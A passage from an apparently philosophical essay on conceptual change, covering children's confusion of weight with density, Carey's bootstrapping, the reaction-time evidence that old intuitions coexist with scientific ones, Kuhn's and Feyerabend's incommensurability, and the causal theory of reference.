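The two accounts agree more than their authors suggest. Smith and colleagues hold that different components of an undifferentiated concept can become prominent in different contexts, so they too would expect a six-year-old to give different answers about the same block in different tasks. The adults are more of a problem for them, because if people who presumably have both concepts also do worse with pairs, doing so cannot show that someone lacks the distinction. Smith and colleagues can reply that they never relied on one task, and that the five- to seven-year-olds' failures extended to the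 verbal task.

Kloos and colleagues treat a child's past experience as part of what produces each answer. This makes their account hard to refute, since they can attribute any improvement with age to experience. It also doesn't specify what the experience has changed, and one natural answer is the child's concepts. They make a stronger point when they warn that a test which makes weight conspicuous may teach children to rely on weight. If so, the ages in the 1985 table depend partly on the order and wording of the tasks. A rule about heavy toys would also cover different toys depending on whether a child saw them one at a time or side by side.

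### Ideas about matter

Smith and colleagues think that weight and density separate because the child's ideas about matter change. They interviewed 32 of the same children about what things are made of. Even the four-year-olds knew that a paper cup cut into pieces is no longer a cup but is still paper. Many of them, though, seemed to think of a material as what someone uses to build a thing, not as what the thing consists of at every point. About a third of the children up to age seven said that a shadow, like a table, is made of some kind of stuff, for example you and the sun.

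The children also disagreed about whether small things weigh anything. Three-quarters of the four- to six-year-olds who were asked said that a piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing, usually because it didn't feel heavy. Three-quarters of the eight- and nine-year-olds said it must weigh a tiny bit. In another interview, the experimenter showed the children a block of clay and a lighter block of playdough of the same size and kept halving both. Half of the oldest children, but none of the four-year-olds, said that the clay piece would always be heavier, however small the pieces got.

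These answers help explain why density is difficult. If weight is what a person feels in the hand, a crumb of clay and a crumb of playdough both weigh nothing, so neither can be the heavier kind of stuff. Density becomes a property of clay itself only when every bit of clay has weight. The interviews covered only eight children at each age, and they show that the two changes happen at about the same time, not that one causes the other.

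### Teaching the distinction

A later project, run by the education research organization TERC with several universities, followed children for longer. Its team includes Carol Smith and Marianne Wiser (Carraher, Doubler and colleagues, 2009, *The Inquiry Project*), so it is not an independent check on their earlier work. The researchers taught one group of pupils a special science curriculum about matter from third to fifth grade, when American children are roughly eight to eleven. According to TERC's *Methods*, they interviewed these pupils four times over two and a half years, and a control group, which had ordinary science lessons, three times.

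One of their tasks closely resembles the 1985 verbal task. As TERC's *Distinguishing heavier from heavier kind of material* describes it, children compare three cylinders of the same size and learn that brass is a heavier material than aluminium, which is a heavier material than a hard black plastic. They then judge different amounts of these materials, such as a light sliver of brass against a much heavier chunk of aluminium. At the start of third grade, fewer than 20% got all three critical comparisons right. By the end of fifth grade, over 60% of the taught pupils did, compared with about 30% of the control pupils.

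This is probably the nearest thing to a replication of the 1985 results. It supports the claim that children confuse weight with density, but casts doubt on the ages reported in 1985. In that study, 75% of the eight- and nine-year-olds answered purely by density, while most of the control pupils in the later project were still making errors at about eleven. The 1985 figure comes from 12 children at a private school. The later task also includes a comparison of two slivers too light for anyone to tell apart by feel, and some children who would have passed the earlier version may have failed because of it. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that children do not learn the distinction simply by getting older.

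It is less certain that the lessons caused the improvement, because the researchers did not interview the control pupils at the start of third grade. TERC's *Comparisons with the Control Students* reports that the control pupils' reading and mathematics scores were comparable to the taught pupils' at one school and better at the other, so the control pupils were probably not weaker initially. By the end of fourth grade, 68% of the taught pupils and 44% of the control pupils gave systematically correct answers on at least one of two density tasks. The control pupils' answers on the density measures had hardly changed in a year.

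One of the two tasks asked pupils to work out what small covered cylinders might be made of. A clever method is to stack three of them to match the height of an uncovered cylinder of known material, then compare the weights. TERC's *Progress Among the Treatment Students* notes that the lessons had discussed "heavy for size" but had never asked pupils to identify a mystery material. By the end of fourth grade, half of the taught pupils used this method, whereas a year earlier most had compared one small cylinder directly with a big one. This makes it less likely that they had merely memorized answers about brass and aluminium.

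The taught pupils' ideas also changed in roughly the order that Smith and colleagues proposed in 1985. During third grade, the share who said that tiny things have weight and take up space rose from 10% to 60%. Two-thirds of those pupils extended the idea to bits of clay too small to see. At that stage, fewer than a third could reliably tell the heaviness of a material from the weight of an object, and half could a year later. But the curriculum taught weight and materials before density, so the order of the changes may partly reflect the order of the lessons.

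## How is a new concept built, and does the old one go away?

A child whose word "heavy" covers both weight and density cannot learn the difference from a definition alone, because a definition that uses "heavy" will not separate them and one that uses "dense" will mean nothing to her. Yet most of the pupils who took the special lessons on matter did learn to tell the two apart. Carey explains this by a process she calls bootstrapping. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey (2011) claims that bootstrapping gives people concepts more powerful than the ones they started with. Sometimes the new concepts are incommensurable with the old ones, meaning that some statements in one set have no translation into the other.

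### From empty words to a concept

Bootstrapping begins with symbols that the learner cannot yet interpret, according to a passage from Carey's 2009 book *The Origin of Concepts* quoted in University of Warwick lecture notes. Physics students learn how force, mass and acceleration are related before they can define any of the three in terms they already understand. Carey calls the sentences and equations they learn placeholder structures. A child can likewise learn to recite that steel is denser than aluminium and that density is weight divided by volume. She may do well on a written test, but so far she knows only how the words go together.

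The child gives the words a meaning partly by analogy. Carol Smith, the first author of the 1985 study, has taught density with diagrams that show an object as a set of boxes with dots in them. Each box stands for a unit of volume and each dot for a unit of weight. If aluminium has one dot per box, steel has about three. A small steel block might be one box with three dots, and a large aluminium block twelve boxes with one dot each. The child can see without dividing anything that the aluminium block has more dots in total and that the steel block's dots are more crowded. Once she matches the total with weight and the crowding with density, she can say without contradicting herself that the aluminium block is heavier and the steel is denser.

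The diagram won't help a child who thinks that a crumb of clay weighs nothing, because it has dots in every box, however small the boxes are. A thought experiment can change her mind. Suppose she cuts a ball of clay into crumbs too light to feel. If no crumb weighed anything, the pile would weigh nothing. But the pile is the same clay as the ball, so each crumb must weigh a little. A balance sensitive enough to tip under one crumb can show the same thing, and Smith counts learning to measure as part of bootstrapping too. By now the child has acquired a concept of density and has also changed her concept of weight, from how hard a thing presses on her hand to an amount that the parts of a thing add up to.

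*Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2004) also applies the idea to the history of mathematics, where "number" once covered only the positive integers and later came to include zero, fractions and negative numbers. Carey doesn't think babies can bootstrap, because it requires words or other explicit symbols. She thinks they have innate concepts of objects, agents and number, which remain in use throughout life.

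Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, accept that people can learn concepts that are not built from earlier ones. They add that people can do so without bootstrapping, and that bootstrapping is not a single process. The density lesson supports the last point, since memorizing a sentence, reading a diagram and reasoning about crumbs have little in common except their result.

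### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept richer than the ones they already have. On his view, learning a concept means guessing what it applies to and checking the guess against examples. A child learning "dense" has to guess something like "dense things are heavy for their size". She can only make that guess if she can already think about being heavy for one's size, so she learns a new word but not a new concept. Fodor concluded that people are born with their basic concepts, and that experience at most triggers them.

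Carey denies that all learning works this way. She holds that a concept's meaning consists of what it refers to and some of the role it plays in reasoning. Placeholder sentences supply some of that role before the learner knows what the words refer to, so the guess the learner eventually confirms can use terms acquired along the way. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), a reply to her critic Rey, Carey presents bootstrapping as one mechanism by which people create new means of representing the world.

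She also argues against theorists who think every concept is built from innate parts. A chemist might define gold as the element with atomic number 79, and it is hard to believe that babies are born with the concept of atomic number. Fodor could avoid this problem by denying that "gold" has a definition, but then he would have to say that nobody learns the concept of gold.

Density is a harder case for Carey than gold. A follower of Fodor can say that the child could already see crowding in the diagram and already had a concept of weight, so she could have thought of crowded weight without the lesson. Carey can reply that the child had only a concept of how heavy things feel, and a feeling in the hand isn't spread through a block and can't be crowded. This seems a good reply, but it moves the dispute to how the child acquired the new concept of weight. The children's answers can't settle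 that dispute, because both sides expect the same answers. But Fodor's view implies that the child could have made a rule against dense toys before the lesson, however clumsily, and Carey's implies that she couldn't have.

### Chi, Vosniadou and diSessa

Other psychologists give different accounts of what the child has to change, and they expect different mistakes. Michelene Chi thinks that learners put many difficult concepts in the wrong basic category. There are only a few of these categories, including substances and processes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that only some descriptions make sense for each category, whether or not they are true. It makes sense to say that a storm lasted an hour, even if it didn't, but not that a stone did. According to Chi, novices treat heat as a substance when it is a process. They should therefore make a set of related mistakes,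 saying that heat can be trapped, that it leaks out of things and perhaps that it makes them heavier. These mistakes should disappear together once novices think of heat as a process.

Joseph Black separated heat from temperature while still inclined to think of heat as a substance, which this account doesn't easily explain. So Chi's shift and Carey's differentiation seem to be different changes, and a person can make one without the other.

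Stella Vosniadou holds that children's ideas rest on a framework theory, a few assumptions so basic that children never state them, such as that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall. When a teacher says that the earth is round, children fit the new fact to these assumptions. In work published in 1992, Vosniadou and William Brewer described children who thought the earth was a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside it. No teacher had told them this, but they probably wouldn't have thought of it if they hadn't been taught that the earth is round. Vosniadou therefore expects teaching to produce new mistakes, and she expects each child's mistakes to be consistent with one another.

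Andrea diSessa thinks novices have no theory, only many small pieces of knowledge that they apply when a situation calls them to mind. One piece is that being closer to something makes its effect stronger. This is true of a campfire, but many people also use it to explain summer, which they think comes when the earth is nearest the sun. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* gives this example and notes that the idea is useful in daily life. DiSessa would expect a novice's answers to vary with the wording and setting of the question, much as Kloos and colleagues expect for sinking and floating. On his view, a teacher has to show students where each piece applies and doesn't have to overthrow anything.

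Shtulman and Lombrozo (2016) point out in *Bundles of Contradiction* that a person who uses one coherent theory in some settings and another elsewhere will give inconsistent answers, so such answers alone do not favour diSessa over the others. They recommend testing people who have had as little teaching as possible. That is sensible, although for a subject such as weight it means testing very young children, who are the least able to explain their answers.

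### Judging statements against the clock

Carey, Chi and Vosniadou all describe how an old concept turns into a new one. Shtulman and Lombrozo argue that these accounts imply replacement, meaning that the old concept no longer exists once the change is complete. *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* compares replacement to remodelling a house, which erases the original layout. The alternative is coexistence, where the old concept survives beside the new one and either may guide a judgment.

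Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested the two views in *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012). According to Scientific American, they asked 150 college students to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as possible. The statements covered five concepts in each of ten subjects. The naive and scientific theories agree on half of the statements. Both imply, for example, that rocks are composed of matter and that numbers are not. The theories conflict on the other half. For example, "fire is composed of matter" is true in the naive theory and false in the scientific one, while "air is composed of matter" is the reverse. If the scientific theory has replaced the naive one, the conflict should not affect how the students respond.

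It made a difference for 43 of the 50 concepts. *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) reported an earlier version with 65 students, whose results by subject appear below. People usually change their concepts before the age of ten in the first five subjects, and later, if at all, in the rest.

| Subject | Correct when theories agree (%) | Correct when they conflict (%) | Seconds when they agree | Seconds when they conflict |
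|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90 | 74 | 3.53 | 4.13 |
| Germs | 90 | 69 | 2.72 | 2.98 |
| Inheritance | 78 | 70 | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Matter | 90 | 61 | 3.25 | 3.65 |
| Physiology | 94 | 71 | 2.83 | 3.35 |
| Astronomy | 83 | 66 | 3.46 | 3.70 |
| Evolution | 72 | 47 | 3.80 | 3.97 |
| Mechanics | 78 | 50 | 4.00 | 4.15 |
| Thermodynamics | 85 | 61 | 3.59 | 4.15 |
| Waves | 81 | 59 | 3.48 | 3.85 |

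The students were slower on the conflicting statements in all ten subjects, and the difference was reliable in all but inheritance and mechanics. These times are stronger evidence for coexistence than the accuracy figures, because the students were still slower when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers. Students who got only half of the conflicting statements about mechanics right may never have learned the scientific theory, and so may have had only the naive one.

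Shtulman and Valcarcel expected less conflict over theories that people abandon early in life. They report an average delay of 0.38 seconds for topics where the theory is abandoned early and 0.51 for topics where it is abandoned late, but the late topics in their own table average only 0.30. *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016) also found a longer average delay among young adults for the early topics, 0.41 seconds against 0.32. An old concept doesn't seem to fade simply because a person gave it up long ago.

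Shtulman and Harrington gave the test to 104 young adults and 48 older adults with an average age of 65. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the delay was 0.36 seconds for the young adults and 0.69 for the older ones. The older adults were slower at everything, but the delay was still a larger share of their response time. Science professors were more accurate than other people their age, and their delay was 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.72 for non-professors. Shtulman and Harrington treat these two delays as comparable because the difference was not statistically reliable, but with only ten science professors, they could easily have missed a real difference.

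Shtulman and Valcarcel also argue that their results count against diSessa's view, because the delay appeared for at least four of the five concepts in every subject area, and because scientists' beliefs are hardly fragmented. The first argument is not strong, since they drew the statements from research on known misconceptions, and fifty separate misconceptions could produce the same pattern. On the second, diSessa's view allows experts to keep all the old pieces and just know better when to use them.

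### What else could cause the delay?

People take longer to agree that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, and nobody explains this by a childhood theory of birds. They may likewise be slow to agree that coral is alive because it is an unusual example of a living thing. This alternative explanation is probably the most serious difficulty for the experiments. Shtulman and Lombrozo concede that the evidence from speed is indirect, and rely on its agreement with other kinds of evidence.

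A later experiment leaves the same difficulty. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, gave 138 students a seven-minute lesson on either life or matter, which explained the science and corrected common mistakes. For the subject of the lesson, the gap in accuracy between intuitive and counterintuitive statements shrank from 10 percentage points to 4. The delay shrank slightly, from 138 to 101 milliseconds, but it shrank as much for the subject the lesson didn't cover. Shtulman and Young conclude that the lesson helped students choose the scientific answer but did not stop the naive one from coming to mind. The results fit coexistence well, but they also fit the penguin explanation, because a lesson can teach someone that coral is alive without making it seem like a typical living thing.

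Brain imaging has similar limits. Kevin Dunbar and colleagues showed students films of two balls of different sizes falling, either together or with the larger one faster. Even in students who correctly judged the first natural and the second unnatural, watching the films increased activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region associated with detecting errors and conflict. Other researchers found the same in physics experts who looked at electric circuits that seem right but are impossible. The activity suggests that these people were suppressing something, but it doesn't show what, and the region is active in many tasks that involve conflict.

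The most direct evidence that old concepts survive comes from Alzheimer's patients. When Deborah Zaitchik and Gregg Solomon asked patients what was alive, many judged by movement, as young children do, and said that the sun and clouds were alive but plants were not. They did not have the same trouble with similarly demanding questions about physical objects, so general confusion probably wasn't the cause. Shtulman and Young cite a 2017 study, with Carey among its authors, in which healthy elderly people also confused life with movement, even when they had plenty of time. Still, the old concept may not have survived in the Alzheimer's patients. Someone who has forgotten her biology lessons might conclude again, from how things look, that whatever moves by itself is alive.

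### Why keep both?

Shtulman and Lombrozo think that old theories coexist with new ones because the old ones remain useful. Many people, for example, wrongly think that a thermostat works like a tap, so that a higher setting makes the heat come faster, but they can still heat their homes well. Everyday language also keeps old ideas in use, as when people speak of a sunrise or a warm coat. Shtulman and Lombrozo doubt that coexistence is explained by unfinished learning, because experts show the delay too.

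Coexistence is compatible with much of what Carey says about how people build new concepts. Physics has no law that uses a fused concept of heat and temperature, but a physicist may still think with one when she chooses a coat. Replacement and coexistence differ more in what they imply for a rule that uses the old concept. If the concept is gone, someone has to restate the rule in new terms or drop it. If it survives, people can go on applying the rule, at least when they are in a hurry, and then reach a different judgment when they stop to think.

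People do not always act on the theory they endorse. Eugene Subbotsky showed adults a wooden box in which a "magic spell" appeared to damage a postage stamp. All of them said it was a trick, but a third refused to put their driving licence in the box, and two-thirds refused to put in their passport.

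## Does a change of theory make the old concepts untranslatable?

People can restate an old rule in new terms only if the new terms can express what the old ones did, and Kuhn thought that sometimes they cannot. In 1962, he and Feyerabend both introduced the word "incommensurable" for such pairs of theories.

Kuhn and Feyerabend took the term "incommensurable" from mathematics, where two lengths are commensurable if some unit fits into each a whole number of times. No unit does so for the side and the diagonal of a square, but we can still compare them, since the diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn likewise insisted that scientists can compare incommensurable theories.

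### How Kuhn narrowed the claim

Kuhn traced the idea to the 1940s, when he was a graduate student and found passages in Aristotle's physics that seemed to be nonsense. They made sense once he realized that the word translated as "motion" covered many sorts of change, including growth and decay as well as a stone's movement from one place to another.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn described three differences between the theories on either side of a scientific revolution. Their supporters use different concepts, and they disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Many of Newton's contemporaries, for example, rejected his mechanics because it didn't explain why bodies attract one another. Later physicists dropped the question until general relativity offered an answer. The third difference, that supporters of rival theories work in different worlds, became one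 of Kuhn's most disputed claims. On Howard Sankey's reading, this first discussion suggested that rival scientists cannot communicate, and that neither neutral experience nor objective standards can settle their disputes.

Kuhn later retreated from this position or, by his own account, had never held it. In a 1969 postscript, he proposed treating supporters of rival theories as members of different language communities who have trouble translating each other. By 1983 he was calling incommensurability "local", meaning that most words keep their meanings when a theory changes, and scientists can use those words to discuss the few that don't. In *Dubbing and Redubbing* (1990), he equated incommensurability with untranslatability and said he had gone too far in 1962 by including differences that had nothing to do with language.

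Kuhn maintained that the local version of incommensurability was the original one. Sankey replies that Kuhn may have intended this but did not convey it. McDowell, in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, sides with Kuhn, arguing that the examples in the 1962 book make no sense if incommensurability affects a whole language at once. McDowell seems right about the examples, but readers told that scientists work in different worlds could hardly have guessed that Kuhn meant only a few clusters of words.

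### Planets and the no-overlap principle

Kuhn's later account concerns kind terms, such as "gold", "dog" and "planet". Two theories are taxonomically incommensurable if they sort the same things into kinds that cut across one another, so that some statements of one theory cannot be translated into the other. Kuhn's explanation relies on his no-overlap principle, under which two kinds in the same theory can share members only if one contains the other. Dogs and mammals share members because all dogs are mammals, but nothing is both a dog and a cat.

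Suppose a town orders a clock that shows the motions of all the planets, and the clockmaker is a Copernican. Ptolemy's kind "planet" and Copernicus's overlap, but neither contains the other, so by the no-overlap principle the clockmaker can't simply add Ptolemy's kind to his own vocabulary under another name.

Kuhn concluded that the new kind has to replace the old one, because people use kinds to make predictions. If some members of a kind behave in a certain way, we expect the others to do the same. A follower of Ptolemy expects planets to travel around the earth, and a Copernican expects them to travel around the sun. Someone who used both kinds at once would expect Mars to do both.

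The overlap by itself does little harm. Calling a spaniel both a dog and a pet causes no trouble, because what we expect of pets doesn't conflict with what we expect of dogs. The planets cause trouble because the expectations do conflict. This suggests a way round Kuhn's argument. The clockmaker can introduce the word "wanderer" for any body that moves against the fixed stars as seen from the earth, and expect nothing else of wanderers. The word then covers Ptolemy's seven bodies without contradicting Copernicus.

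Kuhn could reply that "wanderer" isn't Ptolemy's concept, because Ptolemy's astronomers drew conclusions from "planet" that nobody can draw from "wanderer". This is correct, but to keep his promise the clockmaker only has to know which bodies to put on the clock. A translation can therefore preserve the old concept's extension without preserving its role in reasoning.

Kuhn allowed additions of this kind if speakers keep them apart from the rest of their language. He compared them to "grue", a word philosophers invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but only "green" is useful for predicting the colour of the next one. Historians can learn the old kind terms and teach them to their readers, but everyone in the conversation must always know which set of terms is in use.

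People may not be able to keep old and new concepts apart. The students in Shtulman and Valcarcel's study were slower to judge statements on which their childhood theories conflicted with science, which suggests that the old concepts interfered even when only the scientific ones applied. A professional historian of astronomy is probably better at keeping the two apart than a student with a few seconds to answer.

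A discovery can also fail to fit existing concepts when there is no rival theory. Kuhn asks what people should have said about a creature that lays eggs and suckles its young. If their idea of a mammal included giving birth to live young, neither "mammal" nor "not a mammal" was quite right. Zoologists eventually classed the creature as a mammal, but in Kuhn's view they were answering a slightly different question, because the concept of a mammal had changed.

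### Words that people learn together

Kuukkanen (2010), in *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference*, describes how Kuhn thought people learn kind terms. A teacher points to examples, the learner tries the word on new cases, and the teacher corrects mistakes. The learner finds out how members of a kind resemble one another and how they differ from members of neighbouring kinds. Someone learning "liquid", for instance, also has to learn "solid" and "gas". If the boundaries of one kind change, those of its neighbours usually have to change too.

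Other terms belong together because people learn them from the same laws. For children and for Aristotle's followers, a thrown stone is the standard example of a motion that needs a force, while a falling stone or a spinning top moves without one. For Newton, all three involve forces, and only motion in a straight line at constant speed needs none. Students therefore have to redraw the boundary between forced and unforced motion while they learn Newton's laws.

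"Mass" and "weight" change along with "force". Suppose a student pulls a trolley with a spring balance that reads 6 newtons, and the trolley speeds up by 2 metres per second every second. By Newton's second law, F = ma, the trolley's mass is 6/2 = 3 kilograms. Once she can measure masses, she can learn from observation that bodies attract each other in proportion to their masses, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The trolley would weigh less on the moon than on the earth, but a pan balance, which compares it with standard masses, would give the same reading in both places. Before Newton, scientists weighed things with pan balances and had no reason to distinguish mass from weight.

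Kuhn points out that she could have learned the laws in the other order. If a teacher introduces mass through the law of gravity, the student can then discover the second law by pulling trolleys. The two students would agree about how every trolley moves. But if astronomers found that the moon moved in a way that Newton's theory could not explain, Kuhn thinks the students would respond differently. The first could consider changing the law of gravity, but her language would commit her to the second law. The second could consider changing the second law, but her language would commit her to the law of gravity. If neither change worked, physicists would have to change both laws together, and "force" and "mass" would change their meanings, as Kuhn thinks they did with Einstein.

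"Bind" is probably too strong, since Kuhn grants that most students learn by several routes and can replace one example at a time. Still, his account explains why physicists can revise one law, but not several at once, without changing their vocabulary, and why a concept rarely changes alone.

There is some evidence of this pattern in chemists' writing. Aguilar-Valdez and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2026), in *Modeling Changing Scientific Concepts with Complex Networks*, analyzed 2,337 Royal Society papers from the 1750s to the 1800s that used vocabulary related to the discovery of oxygen. Their program grouped words that tend to occur in the same papers. In the papers of the 1780s, "air" was at the centre of one group, with "acid" among its main words. By the 1800s "acid" had moved to the centre, "oxygen" had appeared at the edge, and "phlogiston" and "calx", the old name for what is left when a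 metal burns or rusts, had dropped out. We would expect this if the concepts changed as a cluster, but a change in chemists' interests could produce the same pattern. The shift also appeared only when the program analyzed each decade without the earlier papers.

### Feyerabend's stricter version

Feyerabend reserved "incommensurable" for theories whose basic principles exclude each other's concepts. On his account, the new theory implies that the old concepts have no extension. A Copernican would say that Ptolemy's "planet" had never covered the sun, the moon or anything else, because nothing in the heavens is the kind of thing Ptolemy described. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), Kuhn said that he used the term more broadly than Feyerabend and that Feyerabend's claims were more sweeping than his own.

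Feyerabend also held that incommensurable theories have no logical relations. Even "the ball fell down" means different things when people deduce it from different theories. For one scientist, it means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, and for another, that gravity pulled it towards the centre of the earth. So if one theory predicted that the ball would fall and the other that it wouldn't, their predictions would not contradict each other. Feyerabend still thought that experiments could decide between such theories. His example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, which Einstein predicted from the theory that matter consists of atoms. The results supported that theory over the thermodynamics of the time.

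Feyerabend's position has an odd consequence for promises. If Ptolemy's "planet" covers nothing, the clockmaker can fulfill the town's order for a clock that shows the motions of the planets by delivering a blank dial. But the town councillors could have pointed to all seven bodies in the sky. Likewise, a physician who recommended dephlogisticated air was recommending something his patients breathed. Feyerabend's account fits "phlogiston" better, because there was never any phlogiston to point to. His account seems right about concepts that people could apply only through a theory, and wrong about concepts that they could also apply by looking.

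### Scientists' own values

Kuhn also thought that scientists lack a common measure for judging theories. Commentators call this methodological incommensurability, and unlike the thesis about kinds, it is directly about values. Scientists prefer theories that are accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful. According to Kuhn, these standards are values that guide a choice, not rules that dictate it, so two scientists can hold all of them and still choose differently.

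Suppose two scientists agree that theory A deserves 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for simplicity, and that theory B deserves 6 and 8. The first gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and simplicity 0.3, so A scores 7.5 and B 6.6. The second reverses the weights, so A scores 5.5 and B 7.4. The scientists agree about both theories and about what makes a theory good, and neither has made a mistake. This example simplifies Kuhn's view, because he denied that scientists share any such procedure for scoring theories. They may also disagree about what counts as simple.

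Kuhn wrote in his 1962 book that scientists resist a new theory unless it seems to solve a recognized problem that nothing else can, and promises to keep much of the old theory's ability to solve problems. Critics still accused him of making the choice between theories irrational. Feyerabend went further than Kuhn, arguing that scientists have made progress by breaking every rule of method anyone has proposed. He concluded that the only universal rule is "anything goes", which he admitted is empty.

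Scientists can change how much weight they give to a value without changing their concepts. An astronomer who came to care more about simplicity might abandon Ptolemy's system for that reason while understanding "planet" exactly as before. It is harder for concepts to change without affecting the standards by which theories are judged. Kuhn thought that these standards vary with the prevailing theory, and the dispute about Newton shows how a new theory can alter what satisfies a value that scientists still hold. Newton's critics and his later followers both wanted mechanics to explain the motions of bodies, but the followers no longer counted an unexplained attraction as a failure.

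### Davidson's objection

Donald Davidson argued that we cannot make sense of the idea of radically different conceptual schemes. He linked having a scheme to having a language, so people with different schemes would have to speak languages that could not be translated into each other. But to say how two schemes differ, we need common ground for describing both. A blog essay, *There are Some Things Words Can’t Describe* (2010), quotes his suggestion that Kuhn's scientists may be "only words apart". Davidson also thought that there is no clear line between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs.

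The second line of criticism Kuhn distinguished is that he tells his readers they cannot translate Aristotle into modern language, and then explains Aristotle in modern English. Hilary Putnam and Philip Kitcher argued, like Davidson, that a historian who succeeds in interpreting an old text has in effect translated it.

Kuhn replied to the first criticism that incommensurability means only that there is no language into which we can translate both theories "without residue or loss". The theories still share most of their vocabulary, which is enough common ground to compare them. He replied to the second that interpreting a text is different from translating it. A translator replaces words in one language with existing words in another, while an interpreter works out how people used the unfamiliar words and so in effect learns a language. Kuhn agreed that anyone with enough imagination and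 effort can understand what another language expresses. But that person becomes bilingual, and may know exactly what a sentence in one language means without having an equivalent for it in the other.

Kuhn's example was the French word *doux*, which can mean sweet, soft, bland, tender or gentle. An English translator has to choose one of these each time and loses the connections among them. In the same way, a modern chemist can often replace "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen" and pick out the right gas. But the replacement hides why Priestley expected things to burn well in it. He thought air without phlogiston had room to absorb more of it. Kuhn complained that critics such as Kitcher tested a translation only by whether its words picked out the same things.

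These replies seem to me enough to answer the charge of incoherence, but they make the thesis more ordinary. 

If *doux* is a case of incommensurability, then French and English are partly incommensurable, but nobody concludes that their speakers live in different worlds. The scientific cases differ in that the two sets of terms also carry conflicting expectations, as with the two kinds of planet.

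Davidson's doubt about the line between concepts and beliefs holds up better. Kuhn claimed that "planets travel around the sun" is incoherent in Ptolemy's vocabulary, since the sun is one of Ptolemy's planets. But a Copernican could have told a follower of Ptolemy that the earth, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn all travel around the sun, and the follower would have understood him and thought him wrong. The list loses a little of what "planet" expresses, because it doesn't cover undiscovered planets, but the two astronomers could have had most of their argument without the word.

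The blog essay objects instead that Kuhn conceded too much by treating a conceptual scheme as a language. In the 1969 postscript, he had observed that students often understand a chapter of their textbook perfectly and then can't solve the problems at the end. They know what F = ma means in words but can't yet pick out the forces and masses in a new situation. Kuhn called what they lack tacit knowledge. If concepts include this kind of skill, someone could translate every sentence of an old theory and still not be able to apply it as its users did. The same would be true of a rule whose users learned from examples what it covers.

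Sankey objects to the later thesis. He accepts that rival theories may give their terms different meanings, but argues that they can still contradict each other if the terms refer to some of the same things. This argument works well for Mars, which both astronomers could point to. Kuhn answered that scientists have good reasons, based largely on observation, for choosing one theory over another, but cannot state both theories in one language and check them against the evidence side by side. For kind terms, Sankey's argument depends on whether a word such as "planet" or "heat" keeps referring to the same things when scientists change their theory, and Kuhn denied that it always does.

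## Can a word keep its referent when its theory is overthrown?

For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers thought a word refers to whatever fits the description its users have in mind. If "planet" means "body that wanders among the stars", it refers to Ptolemy's seven bodies, and a Copernican who attaches another description to the word is talking about something else. Scientists usually take these descriptions from their theories, so on this view a new theory can easily change what their words refer to.

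Around 1970, the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed the causal theory of reference. They argued that people introduce a term by attaching it to something, and that the term keeps referring to that thing whatever its users believe about it. The theory works best for the names of people. Parents name a baby, their friends learn the name from them, and others learn it from the friends. Someone who learns the name this way may have every fact about the person wrong and still be talking about her. Kripke and Putnam extended the idea to words for natural kinds, such as "gold", "tiger" and "water".

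### Water on two planets

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that its rivers and kettles contain a liquid with a very long formula, shortened to XYZ, instead of H₂O. At ordinary temperatures nobody can tell XYZ from water, and English speakers there call it "water". In 1750, a typical speaker on either planet knew nothing of hydrogen or oxygen, and Putnam supposes that the two speakers were exact duplicates, with the same thoughts and feelings. He holds that one was still talking about H₂O and the other about XYZ, so what is in a speaker's head can't settle what his words refer to.

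When someone points to a glass and says "this is water", Putnam takes him to mean that anything is water if it is the same liquid as what is in the glass. The speaker assumes that the glass contains what other people call water, and would take the remark back if it turned out to be gin. Only research can establish whether two samples are the same liquid. If a ship had brought a barrel of XYZ to London in 1750, Londoners would have called it water, and by 1850 their chemists would have refused to. On Putnam's account, the word's meaning would not have changed, and the Londoners of 1750 would have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect.

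Kripke calls a term rigid if it refers to the same thing in every possible situation where it refers to anything. If "water" is rigid, a world with XYZ in its lakes has no water in them, rather than water that is XYZ.

Speakers also depend on one another. Putnam says that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are the same. His word "elm" still refers to elms, because other people can tell the difference. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. Someone who buys a gold wedding ring needs the word "gold", but can leave the testing to a jeweller.

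According to the causal theory, people with different theories can be talking about the same thing. Chemists who thought water was an element and chemists who thought it was a compound disagreed about the same liquid, and the second group was right. Some philosophers hope that moral words such as "wrong" also keep their referents when theories change. The same would apply to rules. If a town in 1750 forbade tanners to foul the water, the rule protected whatever was in the wells and the river, and chemists could revise all their beliefs about it without changing the rule.

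### Which kind gets the name?

Pointing at something doesn't settle which kind the speaker is naming. In *Genes*, Kitcher (1982) imagines a person who points at a tiger and names its kind. The animal is a tiger, but it is also a carnivore, a mammal and a vertebrate, and the speaker sees the same animal whichever kind he means. Philosophers call this the "qua" problem, after the Latin for "as", because the speaker has to pick out the animal as a member of one kind rather than another.

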